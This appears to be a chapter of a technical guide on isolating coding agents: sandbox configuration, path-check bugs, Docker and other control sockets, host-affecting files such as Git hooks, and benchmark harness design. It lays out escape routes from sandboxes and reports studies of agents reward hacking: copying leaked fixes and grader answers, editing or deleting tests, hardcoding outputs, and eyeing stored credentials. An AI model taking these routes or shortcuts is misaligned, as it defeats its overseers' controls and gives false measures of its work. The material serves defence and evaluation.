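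Hooks differ because the agent doesn't call them. The user sets a command to run at a certain moment, such as after every edit, and Claude Code runs it. If a hook runs the shop's code checker after each edit, the checker runs outside the sandbox, even if Claude could run the same checker only inside it.

Ana can write permission rules for the file tools, but the path syntax makes a mistake likely. In the sandbox's own settings, `/home/ana/payroll` is an absolute path. In a Read or Edit rule, a single slash at the start means the project folder, and an absolute path needs two. So the first of these rules, meant to keep the Read tool out of her salary data, refers to a folder inside `shop` that doesn't exist:

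```
Read(/home/ana/payroll/**)      wrong: starts from the project
Read(//home/ana/payroll/**)     right: starts from the top of the file tree
```

Nothing in the rule looks wrong, and only a test with the Read tool itself would reveal the error.

Putting all of Claude Code behind one boundary is the more thorough remedy, but it causes problems for tools that have to reach something on the host. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of its virtual machine partly because some of them work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. The servers had also been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to it could break them.

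Anthropic compares a local MCP server to any other software that a user chooses to install, which is fair as far as trust in the server's author goes. But Ana decides when to use most of her programs, while the agent decides when to call this one, possibly after reading a web page that contains a prompt injection. So she should judge each server by what it could do if someone else chose the requests. Companies that manage their employees' computers can turn off local MCP servers in Claude's desktop application with the `isLocalDevMcpEnabled` setting, and those installed as desktop extensions with `isDesktopExtensionEnabled`.

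### Checking one path and opening another

When a tool runs outside the sandbox, a program often checks a file's path to decide whether the tool may open it. In Cowork's cloud sessions, this check has become the main protection for the user's other folders. The session has no mount of ana's laptop, so when Claude needs a local file, the desktop application checks that the file is in a folder she has connected and then opens it. The default that avoids SharedRoot therefore depends on the application doing this check correctly.

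Path checks are easy to get wrong. Suppose a tool may open only files in `/work/app`. Its author might compare the beginning of the text:

```python
def allowed(path):
    return path.startswith("/work/app")
```

If the previous version of the project is in `/work/app-old`, the function allows every file there too, because that path also begins with `/work/app`. Comparing with `/work/app/`, including the final slash, fixes this but doesn't handle paths that contain `..`, which means the directory above, or that pass through a symbolic link to somewhere else.

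A better check first works out where the path really leads, then compares whole directory names:

```python
import os

def allowed(path):
    root = os.path.realpath("/work/app")
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    return os.path.commonpath([real, root]) == root
```

`realpath` follows all links and removes every `..`. `commonpath` returns the deepest directory that two paths share, which for `/work/app` and `/work/app-old` is only `/work`. The two functions give these answers, where `data` is a link to `/work/payroll`:

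| Requested path | Text comparison | Resolve first, then compare |
|---|---|---|
| `/work/app/cart.js` | Allows | Allows |
| `/work/app-old/customers.csv` | Allows | Refuses |
| `/work/app/../payroll/salaries.csv` | Allows | Refuses |
| `/work/app/data/salaries.csv` | Allows | Refuses |

The kernel follows each link before applying the `..` after it. If `data` is a link to a directory directly inside `/work`, then `/work/app/data/../x` leads to `/work/x`. Deleting each `..` and the name before it from the text first would give `/work/app/x` instead, so it isn't a substitute for resolving the path as the kernel does.

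The function resolves both the requested path and the allowed folder. On a Mac, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a check that resolved only the requested path would refuse everything in an allowed folder under `/tmp`. That error is harmless, but it might lead somebody to remove the check. A rule that blocks a folder can make the opposite error if it compares names exactly. Mac disks normally treat `Payroll` and `payroll` as the same name, so a rule that blocks one spelling can let a request through under the other.

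Even the better function leaves a gap between checking a path and opening the file. If another process replaces a folder with a link in that gap, the program opens a file it never checked. This is a realistic concern because an agent's bash commands can change the workspace while its file tool is running. The Linux system call `openat2` can close the gap by combining the check and the opening into one operation. The program gives the kernel an already opened directory and a path below it, and the kernel refuses to open anything outside that directory.

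If ana's `~/.claude` is a link to the folder where she keeps all her settings, a rule for the link alone would leave that folder open, so Claude Code's sandbox blocks both on macOS. If a link replaces a protected settings file during a session, the sandbox also blocks writes to the link's target, but only from the next command onwards.

Configuration B avoids most of this. When a command follows a symbolic link to `/home/ana/payroll`, the kernel looks for that path in the sandbox's own file tree and doesn't find it, so the symbolic links in the workspace don't need checking. Hard links remain a problem in both designs because they have no target to resolve.

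Comparing text is more acceptable where a mistake keeps a restriction in place. Claude Code uses it for `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. If ana lists `docker *` and Claude types `/usr/local/bin/docker`, the text doesn't match and the command stays inside. In a chain of commands, all of them must match before any can leave the sandbox. These rules will sometimes block a command that ana meant to exclude, but they don't expose her files.

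### Control sockets

Suppose the shop's tests need a database, and the agent uses Docker to start one. The `docker` command sends requests through the socket file `/var/run/docker.sock` to Docker's daemon, the background service that creates containers. A request can name a host folder to mount in the new container. The daemon runs outside the sandbox, usually as root, so the limits on the agent's commands don't apply to the daemon.

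For this reason, Anthropic warns that allowing access to Docker's socket "effectively grants access to the host system". Ana might have shared only `shop` and still given the agent a way to obtain `payroll`. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't prevent this, because it blocks changes to the socket file but still lets a process send requests to Docker through it.

People make this mistake, usually because something in a build needs Docker, and capable models can notice it. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested models on SandboxEscapeBench and found that they exploited known misconfigurations, including writable host mounts. The updated paper reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, saturates the public set of tasks.

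The safest remedy is to leave the Docker socket out. If the agent needs Docker only occasionally, Ana can run those commands herself. If it needs Docker all the time, she can put the agent in a virtual machine with its own Docker daemon. The agent can then request any mount, but the daemon can only mount files from the virtual machine and the folders she has shared with it.

`docker` doesn't work in Claude Code's own sandbox, so Claude Code's documentation instead suggests adding a pattern such as `docker compose *` to `excludedCommands`. This keeps all other commands from reaching the socket, but matching commands run with ana's full access. The file that tells `docker compose` which folders to mount is normally in the project, where the agent can edit it, so she should read it before approving the command.

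Whether the sandbox blocks sockets depends on the operating system and on what ana has installed. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox blocks them with a seccomp filter, which Anthropic lists as optional. Without the filter, the sandbox can work as documented and still let commands connect to socket files that ana's account has permission to use. This probably includes Docker's socket if she belongs to the group that can control Docker. If the filter is missing, the `/sandbox` panel shows a Dependencies tab, and ana can install the filter with Anthropic's sandbox runtime package.

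The same filter matters on Windows because WSL2 uses a socket to pass on requests to start Windows programs. If the filter is missing or the user has turned on `allowAllUnixSockets`, a sandboxed Linux command can start a program on the Windows host, outside the sandbox.

Macs have a similar channel called Apple Events, which lets one application send instructions to another. Claude Code blocks it by default. Some logins that open a browser need it, and a user can allow it with the `allowAppleEvents` setting. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can then start other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt. A project's settings file can't turn this setting on, so Ana doesn't have to worry that a repository she downloads will do it.

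Network ports can play the same role. On a Mac, the `allowLocalBinding` setting lets sandboxed commands connect to every service on the computer that listens for local connections. Ana might turn it on so the tests can reach her database. If she is also running a debugger that accepts local connections without a password, a sandboxed command could use it to act outside the sandbox. Before opening a socket or port, she should therefore consider what the service behind it can do, as well as whether she trusts it.

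### Sandboxes that do not start

Everything so far assumes that the agent's commands run in a sandbox. But if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs them without one, even when ana has turned sandboxing on in her settings.

Suppose ana puts `"enabled": true` in the sandbox settings of `shop` and shares the repository with ben. She works on a Mac, where the sandbox needs no extra software. He works directly in Windows, which the sandbox doesn't support. Both have the same settings file, but Claude Code sandboxes only her commands. If ben moved to Linux without installing bubblewrap or socat, a program that relays the sandbox's network traffic, he would still have no sandbox.

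The remedy is the `failIfUnavailable` setting, which Anthropic's recommended configuration for companies combines with another:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The last line stops Claude from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Commands on the `excludedCommands` list still run outside it, so an administrator has to check that list as well.

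With this configuration, Claude Code no longer starts on ben's Windows computer. A company with a mix of machines can have Windows users run Claude Code in WSL2 or a container, or it can apply the settings only to Macs and Linux machines. The second option leaves Windows users without a sandbox, but at least the administrator has chosen this knowingly.

A sandbox can also start in a weaker form than its user expects. Bubblewrap often can't start normally inside a container because the container doesn't let it create a fresh `/proc`, the directory where Linux provides information about processes. The `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting gets around this by reusing the container's `/proc`. Anthropic says this considerably weakens security and should be used only if the container itself provides the isolation. Another setting, `sandbox.filesystem.disabled`, keeps the network limits but lets commands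 read and write wherever the user can. With it on, the sandbox still runs but doesn't protect `payroll`. This setting can be turned on in ana's personal settings but not in a project's settings file.

Cowork, by contrast, never runs shell commands on the host when the virtual machine for a local session doesn't start. The commands return "workspace unavailable" until the machine recovers, so the failure doesn't give them access to more files. Claude can still answer and use its file tools, which always run on the host.

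## How files written in a shared folder can affect the host

Suppose ana's sandbox works as she intended, so that the agent's commands can write only to `shop` and can't reach any control socket, and every tool runs behind the boundary. The agent can still affect the rest of her laptop, because ana's own programs also use the files in `shop`, and some of those files control what a program does. If ana later runs a script that the agent wrote, the script runs outside the sandbox with all her rights.

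*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that four coding agents wrote files that trusted programs outside the sandbox then acted on. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Cursor and OpenAI fixed the problems in their products, while Google downgraded its two problems and did not patch them.

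### One build script, two file trees

The web shop has a product list, `products.csv`, and ana wants customers to be able to download it. She asks the agent to make the build copy it into `public`, the folder that her web server publishes. The agent works in configuration B, where `shop` appears at `/workspace`. It changes one line in `package.json`, the file where a Node.js project defines its build commands:

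```
before:  "build": "node build.js"
after:   "build": "cp ../*/*.csv public/ && node build.js"
```

The new command goes up one directory and copies the CSV files from every folder it finds there. This is a mistake, since `products.csv` is in the project itself, but the agent's test doesn't reveal it:

| | The agent builds in the sandbox | Ana builds on her laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | `/workspace` | `/home/ana/shop` |
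| `..` leads to | `/` | `/home/ana` |
| Files copied to `public` | `products.csv` | `products.csv` and `salaries.csv` |

The next time ana publishes the site, anyone can download her employees' salaries, even though the sandbox worked as intended and the agent never had access to `payroll`.

This was an accident, but a prompt injection could lead the agent to write something deliberately harmful in the same place. In both cases, a successful test in the sandbox is weak evidence that the script is safe, because it will have access to more files and have more permissions on the host.

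Ana could run every build in the sandbox, which would have kept `salaries.csv` out of `public`. But she would have to set up her usual tools there, and if the project produced a desktop program instead of a website, she would still want to run it on her laptop.

### Which program reads which file

Docker lists the kinds of workspace file that can run code during ordinary development work. The table adds shell startup files and Git's configuration:

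| File or folder | What reads it | When |
|---|---|---|
| `.git/hooks/` | Git | When ana commits, switches branches, merges or pushes |
| `.git/config` | Git | When she runs almost any Git command in the project |
| `.vscode/tasks.json`, `.idea/` | Her code editor | When she opens the project or starts a task |
| `package.json`, `Makefile`, `Cargo.toml` | npm, make or Cargo | When she builds the project or installs its packages |
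| `.bashrc`, `.zshrc` in her home directory | Her shell | When she opens a terminal |
| `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml`, `.gemini/settings.json` | A coding agent that she runs on the host | When it starts, or when an event triggers a hook |
| `.github/workflows/`, `.gitlab-ci.yml` | GitHub's or GitLab's automation | When somebody pushes the code |

The automation files don't run on ana's laptop, but they may run with passwords for publishing the shop.

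A Git hook is a program that Git runs at a point determined by the program's file name, according to Git's manual page *githooks(5)*. Git runs `pre-commit` before it records a commit, `post-checkout` after ana switches branches and `pre-push` before it sends anything to a server. The `--no-verify` option of `git commit` skips `pre-commit` but not `prepare-commit-msg`, so ana can't rely on it to avoid a hook she doesn't know about.

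`.git/config` is easier to overlook because it looks like a list of preferences. Some of its settings specify programs that Git runs, such as the pager, which shows long output one screen at a time. Another, `core.hooksPath`, makes Git look for hooks in a different folder.

Shared folders posed this problem before coding agents existed. *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, a 2017 discussion on Git's mailing list, describes a system administrator who runs `git log` in a user's repository. Git passes the output to the pager that the user configured, so the user's chosen command runs with the administrator's rights. In a reply, King (2017) called it safest to clone an untrusted repository and look only at the clone, but added that nobody does this. Git's documentation later gave similar advice, warning against running most Git commands in an untrusted `.git` directory but saying that it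 is safe to clone one and work in the clone.

Shell startup files are a risk mainly when someone has shared too much. Bash doesn't normally read a `.bashrc` in `shop`, but in configuration C the agent can change the one in ana's home directory, and her next terminal will run it. Anthropic warns of the same risk in letting commands write to folders on `$PATH`, the list of places the shell looks for programs. If ana made such a folder writable so that the agent could install a tool, the agent could also replace a program she uses every day.

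Settings for coding agents become a risk when ana runs agents in more than one place. Suppose she uses Claude Code in a virtual machine with `shop` mounted as writable, then starts Claude Code in the same folder on her laptop. If the first session wrote a hook into `.claude/settings.json`, the second would run it on the host. Docker's own environment files can also contain commands for the host, but `sbx` shows them to ana and asks for her approval before running them.

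### What four defences do with the same files

Ana can make some files read-only, give the agent a private clone, rely on write-protected paths in Claude Code's sandbox, or review the agent's changes before she uses them. The table shows what would happen to five files an agent might change. `.husky` is a folder where Husky, a JavaScript tool, keeps Git hooks. `node_modules` holds the project's installed packages, which Git usually ignores.

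| Changed file | Only `.git` is read-only | Private clone | Claude Code's sandbox | Visible in `git diff`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Blocked | Stays in the clone | Blocked | No |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Reaches the host | Reaches the host if ana merges it | Blocked | If Git tracks it |
| `.husky/pre-commit` | Reaches the host | Reaches the host if ana merges it | Apparently reaches the host | If Git tracks it |
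| `package.json` | Reaches the host | Reaches the host if ana merges it | Reaches the host | Yes |
| A program in `node_modules` | Reaches the host | Stays in the clone | Reaches the host | No |

Mounting the whole project read-only would block all five changes. This would work well if ana only wants the agent to explain the code or look for bugs, but the agent couldn't fix anything, and tests that write temporary files into the project would fail.

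A compromise is to protect only Git's own folder. In configuration B, ana would add a second line after the one that mounts the project:

```
  --bind /home/ana/shop /workspace \
  --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git /workspace/.git \
```

The agent can then edit the code and read its history, but ana has to make the commits.

Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* describes a similar arrangement, in which Ana creates a linked worktree on her laptop and shares only that folder. The agent can't reach the main repository's hooks or configuration, and it can't use Git at all. But it can change the worktree's `.git` file, which contains the repository's location, so Ana should check that file before she runs Git there.

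### Fetching from a private clone

In Docker's clone mode, the agent commits to a copy of the repository inside the virtual machine. When it has finished, ana runs these commands on her laptop, where `sandbox-shop` stands for the sandbox and `product-download` for the agent's branch:

```
git fetch sandbox-shop
git log sandbox-shop/product-download
git diff main..sandbox-shop/product-download
```

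The first command copies the agent's commits into ana's repository without changing the files she works on. The others show her the commits and how the branch differs from `main`. Git doesn't transfer hooks or configuration with commits, so any that the agent put in its own `.git` directory stay in the virtual machine. All three commands use the configuration on her laptop, which the agent couldn't change.

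In clone mode, ana could find the changed build line in the output of `git diff` before it reached her working files. If she overlooked it and merged the branch, her next build would copy the salary data as before.

Ana also gives up some convenience, because she can't watch the edits appear in her editor, and she can't fetch the agent's commits while the sandbox is stopped. If she removes the sandbox before fetching the commits, she loses them. Docker suggests the agent can also push its branch directly to a server such as GitHub. That saves Ana a step, but a changed automation file may then run on the server before she has looked at it.

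A separate branch in a writable repository doesn't provide the same protection. Docker's *Workspace trust*, an older guidance page, said the `--branch` option was "not a security boundary", because the agent still had the full repository mounted. Docker has since replaced that option with `--clone`.

Processes in a local Docker sandbox can also affect the host without using project files, by putting text on its clipboard. Docker therefore advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting. This check matters most before pasting into a terminal.

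### Protected paths in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the project but blocks writes to certain paths inside it. Anthropic describes four groups of protected paths:

- Claude Code's own files, such as its settings, skills, hooks and `.mcp.json`, in the working directory and every directory above it
- shell startup files, `.gitconfig`, `.vscode`, `.idea`, and the hooks and configuration in `.git`, in the working directory only
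- files named `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs` at the top of the working directory, along with certain `config` and `hooks` entries there
- most of `~/.claude`, plus `~/.claude.json` and the file that stores Claude Code's login

The third group is included to prevent a workaround for the second. If a folder contains `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs`, Git can treat the folder itself as a bare repository, which has no separate `.git` directory. Git would then read its configuration and hooks from the folder. On Linux, the sandbox deletes any of these three that appear while a command is running.

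Like the sandbox's other limits, this protection covers child processes. If `npm test` runs a script that tries to change `.git/config`, the write fails even though the command contains nothing suspicious.

Adding all of `shop` to `allowWrite` doesn't make these paths writable, and neither does a permission rule that lets Claude edit them. Anthropic explains that a command able to change these files could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or MCP server that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox. That is probably also why no allow rule lifts the protection. Allow rules are stored in the protected settings files, so one careless rule could let a command rewrite all the others. The only setting that turns the protection off is `sandbox.filesystem.disabled`, which also removes every other file limit.

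The built-in editing tools run outside the sandbox, so they have a separate list, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes. Claude Code checks that list before any allow rules in the settings files, so a rule such as `Edit(.claude/**)` doesn't approve a write in advance. But ana can approve a write when Claude Code prompts her, and for `.claude` she can approve all further edits in the session. If she has a classifier review actions, it may approve the write instead.

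Anthropic says Claude Code skips permission prompts for protected paths in `bypassPermissions` mode and in plan-mode sessions where the user could switch to that mode.

The editing tools' list includes `.husky`, `.npmrc` and `.pre-commit-config.yaml`, which can all affect what runs on the host, but Anthropic's description of the sandbox's list doesn't mention them. A sandboxed command can apparently change files that the Edit tool would need permission to change. Ana can fix this by adding those paths to `denyWrite`.

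Neither list includes `package.json` or `Makefile`, so protected paths would not have stopped the change to ana's build. Leaving these files out is reasonable, since coding agents routinely add packages and build steps.

The protection sometimes blocks normal Git commands. If ana asks Claude to switch to a branch with a different version of a file in `.vscode`, Git has to replace that file and fails with "unable to unlink old". Claude may then offer to run the command again outside the sandbox, where its list no longer applies. It is safer for ana to run the Git command herself, or at least to read the request carefully before approving it.

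On Linux, the sandbox blocks writes to a protected file that doesn't exist yet by putting an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs. If something kills the session before the clean-up, that file stays behind and can stop Claude Code from saving ana's settings. `claude doctor` finds these leftover files so that she can delete them.

### Reviewing changes before using them

Docker tells users to treat files an agent changed in a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's owner can inspect before accepting. The comparison is useful because developers already know to read a stranger's code before running it.

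The comparison with a stranger's pull request fits clone mode better than a direct mount. A pull request stays on a server until ana accepts it, but with a direct mount the agent's changes are in her working folder as soon as it saves them. She is supposed to review them before she commits, builds or opens the project in an editor, but she may have had `shop` open the whole time. VS Code asks whether she trusts a folder when she first opens it, and she will already have said yes for her own project.

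The order of the review matters too, because `git diff` reads `.git/config`. If the agent could write to `.git`, ana should look at that folder before using Git:

```
cat .git/config
ls -la .git/hooks
git diff HEAD
git status --ignored
```

The first two commands don't start Git. In the configuration, she should look for settings that name a program or a different hooks folder. A new repository's `hooks` folder normally contains only examples ending in `.sample`, which Git doesn't run, so she should be able to explain any other file there. Her editor may already have run Git in the background to show the current branch, so keeping `.git` unwritable is safer than relying on a check afterwards.

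`git diff HEAD` shows changes to tracked files since the last commit. If the agent has made commits, the comparison has to be with the last commit from before the session instead. `git status --ignored` lists untracked and ignored files, which the diff leaves out.

Review takes time, and people get worse at it as the changes grow, much as they do with permission prompts. The error in ana's build command is only a few characters long, and the same diff might contain hundreds of lines of shop code. She is more likely to catch it if she starts with the files that her own programs run, such as `package.json`, and reads those line by line.

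She can't review `node_modules` that way, because it may contain thousands of files. If the agent could write to it, she can delete the folder and install the packages again on her laptop. npm may run scripts from the packages as it installs them, so she should first check whether the agent added anything to `package.json` or to `package-lock.json`, which records the exact version of each package.

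## Files an agent can reach but was not meant to use

Configuration C mounts ana's whole home directory by mistake, so listing `/workspace` prints `payroll` next to `shop`, and the agent can open the salary data without bypassing any isolation. If ana asked only for a bug fix and didn't mention her other folders, this access doesn't establish whether the agent has permission to read `payroll`. Reviewing the agent's changes won't show her what it read.

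A file is reachable if the agent's commands can open it, which depends on mounts, permissions and path rules. Using it is authorised if somebody entitled to decide has agreed to that use. The agent may still not know what they agreed to, because nobody told it. These can come apart:

| File | Reachable? | Authorised? | What ana told the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's code | Yes | Yes | To fix a bug in it |
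| The shop's tests | Yes | To read and run, but not to delete | Nothing |
| `payroll` in configuration C | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Payment documentation that she forgot to mount | No | Yes | To consult it |

### Does mounting a folder give permission?

An agent can't ask about every file, so it is tempting to say "it was mounted, so the agent may use it". That argument needs four premises:

1. Somebody chose to mount the folder that contains the file.
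2. They did so because they wanted the agent to use the file.
3. They had the right to allow this.
4. Their permission covers what the agent is about to do with the file.

The argument fails for `payroll` in configuration C because nobody wanted the agent to use the salaries. A script mounted whatever directory ana was in. Even if she had meant to share the folder, she may have no right to send her employees' salaries to a model provider. In configuration A, somebody chose to mount the whole host so that programs would work, but did not consider each file.

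The shop's test suite is different, because ana wants the agent to read and run the tests and has every right to allow it. But she hasn't agreed to everything the agent could do with them. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark for this kind of behaviour, gives the example of an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug. An agent can also write code that works only for the tests. If one test checks that three mugs cost 27 euros, this line would pass it:

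```
if (item === "mug" && quantity === 3) return 27;
```

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists code that depends on sample inputs or expected strings as a sign of overfitting. The agent read only files it was allowed to read, but the shop still can't calculate prices.

It is harder to tell whether an agent is meant to use scoring code. Suppose a company tests agents on programming tasks and `score.py` is in the folder next to the task. The company may have put it there so that the agent can measure its progress, or somebody may have forgotten to remove it. The mount looks the same in both cases. The agent may run the script if the instructions allow it, but copying the expected answers out of it would still invalidate the test. If the instructions don't mention the script, the agent should ask or leave it alone.

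A mount is some evidence that the agent has permission to use the files in it. It is good evidence if ana typed the path of one reference folder, but poor evidence if a default or a script chose the path. The agent often can't tell which happened from inside the sandbox.

### What a careful agent could work out

On the opposing view, a careful agent shouldn't need an explicit rule. Fixing a web shop doesn't require salary data, and names such as `payroll` and `.ssh` make that clear before the agent opens anything. It could stay in `shop` and add a note to its answer:

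> `/workspace` also contains `payroll`, `notes` and `.ssh`. I haven't opened them. You may want to mount only `shop`.

Reading this takes Ana a few seconds and alerts her to a mistake she may not have noticed. If the agent avoided the folders without mentioning them, they would stay exposed to the next session and to every script that runs in it.

It is reasonable to want this from an agent, but the scope of a task isn't always clear. The shop's build might read a shared configuration file from a neighbouring folder, or the bug might be in the code that exports sales commissions to `payroll`. An agent that never left `shop` would fail at such tasks, and one that asked about every file would bring back approval fatigue. A sensible compromise is for the agent to open the files the task plainly needs, ask about doubtful ones and report anything that looks like a mistake. Experiments are needed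 to find out whether current models do this.

### Why the evidence comes from benchmarks

Benchmarks make it easier to study when an agent opens files without good reason. Nobody records this on an ordinary laptop, but benchmark makers know the answers and can search the logs for an agent that looked them up. SWE-bench, for example, uses real bugs from public software projects. Epoch AI explains that the model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and the evaluation harness then applies the model's patch and runs tests on it. Since the project's developers have already fixed the bug, their solution may still be somewhere in the agent's file tree.

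Researchers call the use of such shortcuts reward hacking or cheating, but their definitions differ. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it was built, so a model can cheat without breaking any rule it was given. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts actions as cheating if they are outside the task's scope or forbidden by its rules.

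In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the reward in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, according to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). According to Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), METR's cases included models that found leaked solutions in a task's metadata or copied the grader's answers.

Users of SWE-bench also reported in 2025 that agents were reading later commits in the repositories they had to repair. SWE-bench had set each repository back to an old commit, but Git keeps later commits on disk until a clean-up removes them, and one of those commits may contain the fix.

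CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then searched its own logs. Agents had found the solution to one security task accidentally left in a configuration file. CAISI also checked five models on 498 SWE-bench tasks, with one run per task. Claude Opus 4 had viewed some later commits, but none contained the fix it needed. OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks by looking up newer code online. Successful cheating was rare in these logs, though CAISI describes its counts as lower bounds.

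### How often newer models look for answers

Later studies found much higher rates. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the makers of the coding agent Cursor, who used task images that still contained later commits. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the developers of a family of open language models, describes an audit of successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Gui removed the answers before the agents started and counted attempts to find them, as did Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues in *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026).

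| Study | Models and runs | What the agents could reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, 731 runs | Later commits and the web | 9% took the fix from later commits, 57% from the web |
| *K2-Horizon* | 500 successful runs on 89 tasks | Answers in some scripts and task files, and online | 4.8% flagged, including 1.6% that read an answer in a script |
| Gui | Nine models, 20 tasks, three runs each | Cleaned repository and container files, no network | Nearly every model searched for answers; attempts on 18 tasks |
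| Ludwig and colleagues | Three open models, 413 tasks, three runs each per condition | Cleaned repository, with and without the web | With default instructions, 55.5–91.0% of runs included an attempt |

These results aren't directly comparable. Jain's percentages are for agents that retrieved a solution, while Ludwig and colleagues also count failed attempts and agents that reproduced a fix from memory. Gui also treats running `git log --all`, which lists the commits on every branch, as honest work, while Ludwig and colleagues treat it as cheating. Gui's most serious category includes `mount` and `ls /usr/src`, which a developer might run for innocent reasons.

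Gui's and Jain's results for Claude Opus 4.8 seem to conflict. Gui saw the model search outside the repository only in a task about a broken build, where looking at installed packages is part of the work, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer cheat in this way. But Jain found the same model retrieving fixes in most runs. Gui's agents had no network access and could only read files and propose a plan, whereas Jain's could reach the web and later commits. Jain also found that attempts became more common when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. Finding no cheating in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat in another.

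Agents seem most likely to search when they are stuck. In Gui's study, attempts were concentrated on the harder tasks, and no model made any when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. In a difficult Linux task, a DeepSeek model searched the disk for another copy of the source code, looked for leftover commits and tried the internet. It found nothing and went back to planning its own fix.

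In Gui's sandbox, such searches reached only a container's files, but Gui points out that on a developer's computer they would reach the home directory, other repositories and credentials. These studies measure how often agents look for answers to programming problems, not how often an agent would open salary data that couldn't help it. Agents may be more likely to open credentials than salary data. In one run quoted in *K2-Horizon*, the agent describes a GitHub token in `/etc/github` as a "new lead".

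Gui believes models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui studied finished models and didn't test what caused the behaviour. Another possible cause is that nobody told the models not to look.

### Telling the agent what it may use

Ludwig and colleagues tested this by running every task with two sets of instructions. The default set neither allowed nor forbade looking up a solution. The other added a passage that told the agent to write its own solution and listed forbidden sources, including later commits, package caches and hidden information in the file system. It also warned that the evaluators would discard any solution if the agent had sought outside help.

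With the added passage, attempts fell to between 0.9% and 14.2% of runs. The drop was even clearer in the category that includes searching the file system and package caches, from 14.1–59.5% of runs with the default instructions to at most 1.2% with the passage.

Language models judged these runs and may have missed some attempts. Two of the researchers checked 100 tasks for one model. When the model had the passage and network access, they found attempts in 33% of runs, compared with the judges' 21%. They had favoured tasks on which the model's behaviour varied, so neither figure is a general rate. They also found attempts in 91% of the runs without the passage, so the improvement was large by their count too. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the threat.

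For ana, a few lines would settle most of the doubtful cases:

```
Work only in /workspace/shop.
You may read and run the tests, but don't change or delete them.
Don't open other folders, even if your commands can reach them.
If you notice any, tell me their names.
```

These lines don't block access to any files. When `cat` opens a file, the kernel checks permissions and path rules, not ana's message. The model may misread or disregard the message, and a prompt injection may make it do something else. Programs that the agent starts don't receive the message. If a package used by `npm test` searches the neighbouring folders, it can read `payroll` even if the agent follows every instruction.

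AISI's cybersecurity tasks specify what a model may attack and which actions it must avoid, yet all five models it analyzed tried to cheat in some runs. AISI ran each model 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

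### Keeping answers and scoring code away from the agent

Benchmark builders can prevent many of these shortcuts by giving the agent and the scorer separate containers. The agent's container holds the code and the task. When the agent finishes, the harness saves the agent's patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the code in the scorer's container, and only then adds the hidden tests.

| File | While the agent works | During scoring |
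|---|---|---|
| Project code | Writable | Fresh copy with the agent's patch |
| Visible tests | Readable | Fresh copy |
| Hidden tests | Absent | Added after the patch |
| Later commits | Absent | Only if the tests need them |
| Reference solution | Absent | Absent |
| Program that decides the score | Absent | Outside the container that runs the patch |

Leaving the hidden tests out of the agent's environment prevents the agent from reading them. Replacing test files with fresh copies before scoring undoes any tampering. CAISI found that five models had each edited test files on one or two SWE-bench tasks, but this gained them nothing because the harness restored the files.

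*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a flaw in SWE-bench, which accepts test results from a container that the agent's patch can change. Even if the harness restores known files, the patch can add others that affect the results. A fresh container has the same weakness if the harness applies the whole patch there and accepts whatever results the tests report. The harness should therefore accept changes only to the source files the task concerns, and a program outside the container should compare the output with the expected answers.

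According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of another model scored its submissions in a separate environment during training. They also removed later commits and files that could reveal the reference solution. A language model then inspected each submission that passed, and those it classified as successful hacks received no reward. Preventing shortcuts matters more in training than in a test, because rewarding a shortcut teaches the model to use it again.

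There are two common ways to remove later commits. Cursor's harness deletes the `.git` folder, creates a new repository with a single commit and restores the original history for scoring. This is simple, but the agent loses the earlier history, which developers often read to learn why code is the way it is. Superconductor, a company that compares coding agents, keeps the history up to the starting commit and deletes all other branches, links to remote repositories and leftover commits. This is closer to normal work but easier to get wrong. Jain notes that SWE-bench's maintainers had to do more cleaning in early 2026 after their first fix.

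An agent with a clean repository can still search the web for the solution. After Poolside, a company that develops coding models, cleaned the local project, its agent tried to find the solution on GitHub. To prevent this, Cursor's harness blocks network access except to a list of package registries. With both the repository's history and the network restricted, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Some of the drop may come from blocking legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

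Not every evaluation needs these restrictions. If a company wants to know how well an agent uses everything in a real codebase, access to the history is part of the task. The instructions should then allow it, so that the agent and anyone reading the score know what the test permits.

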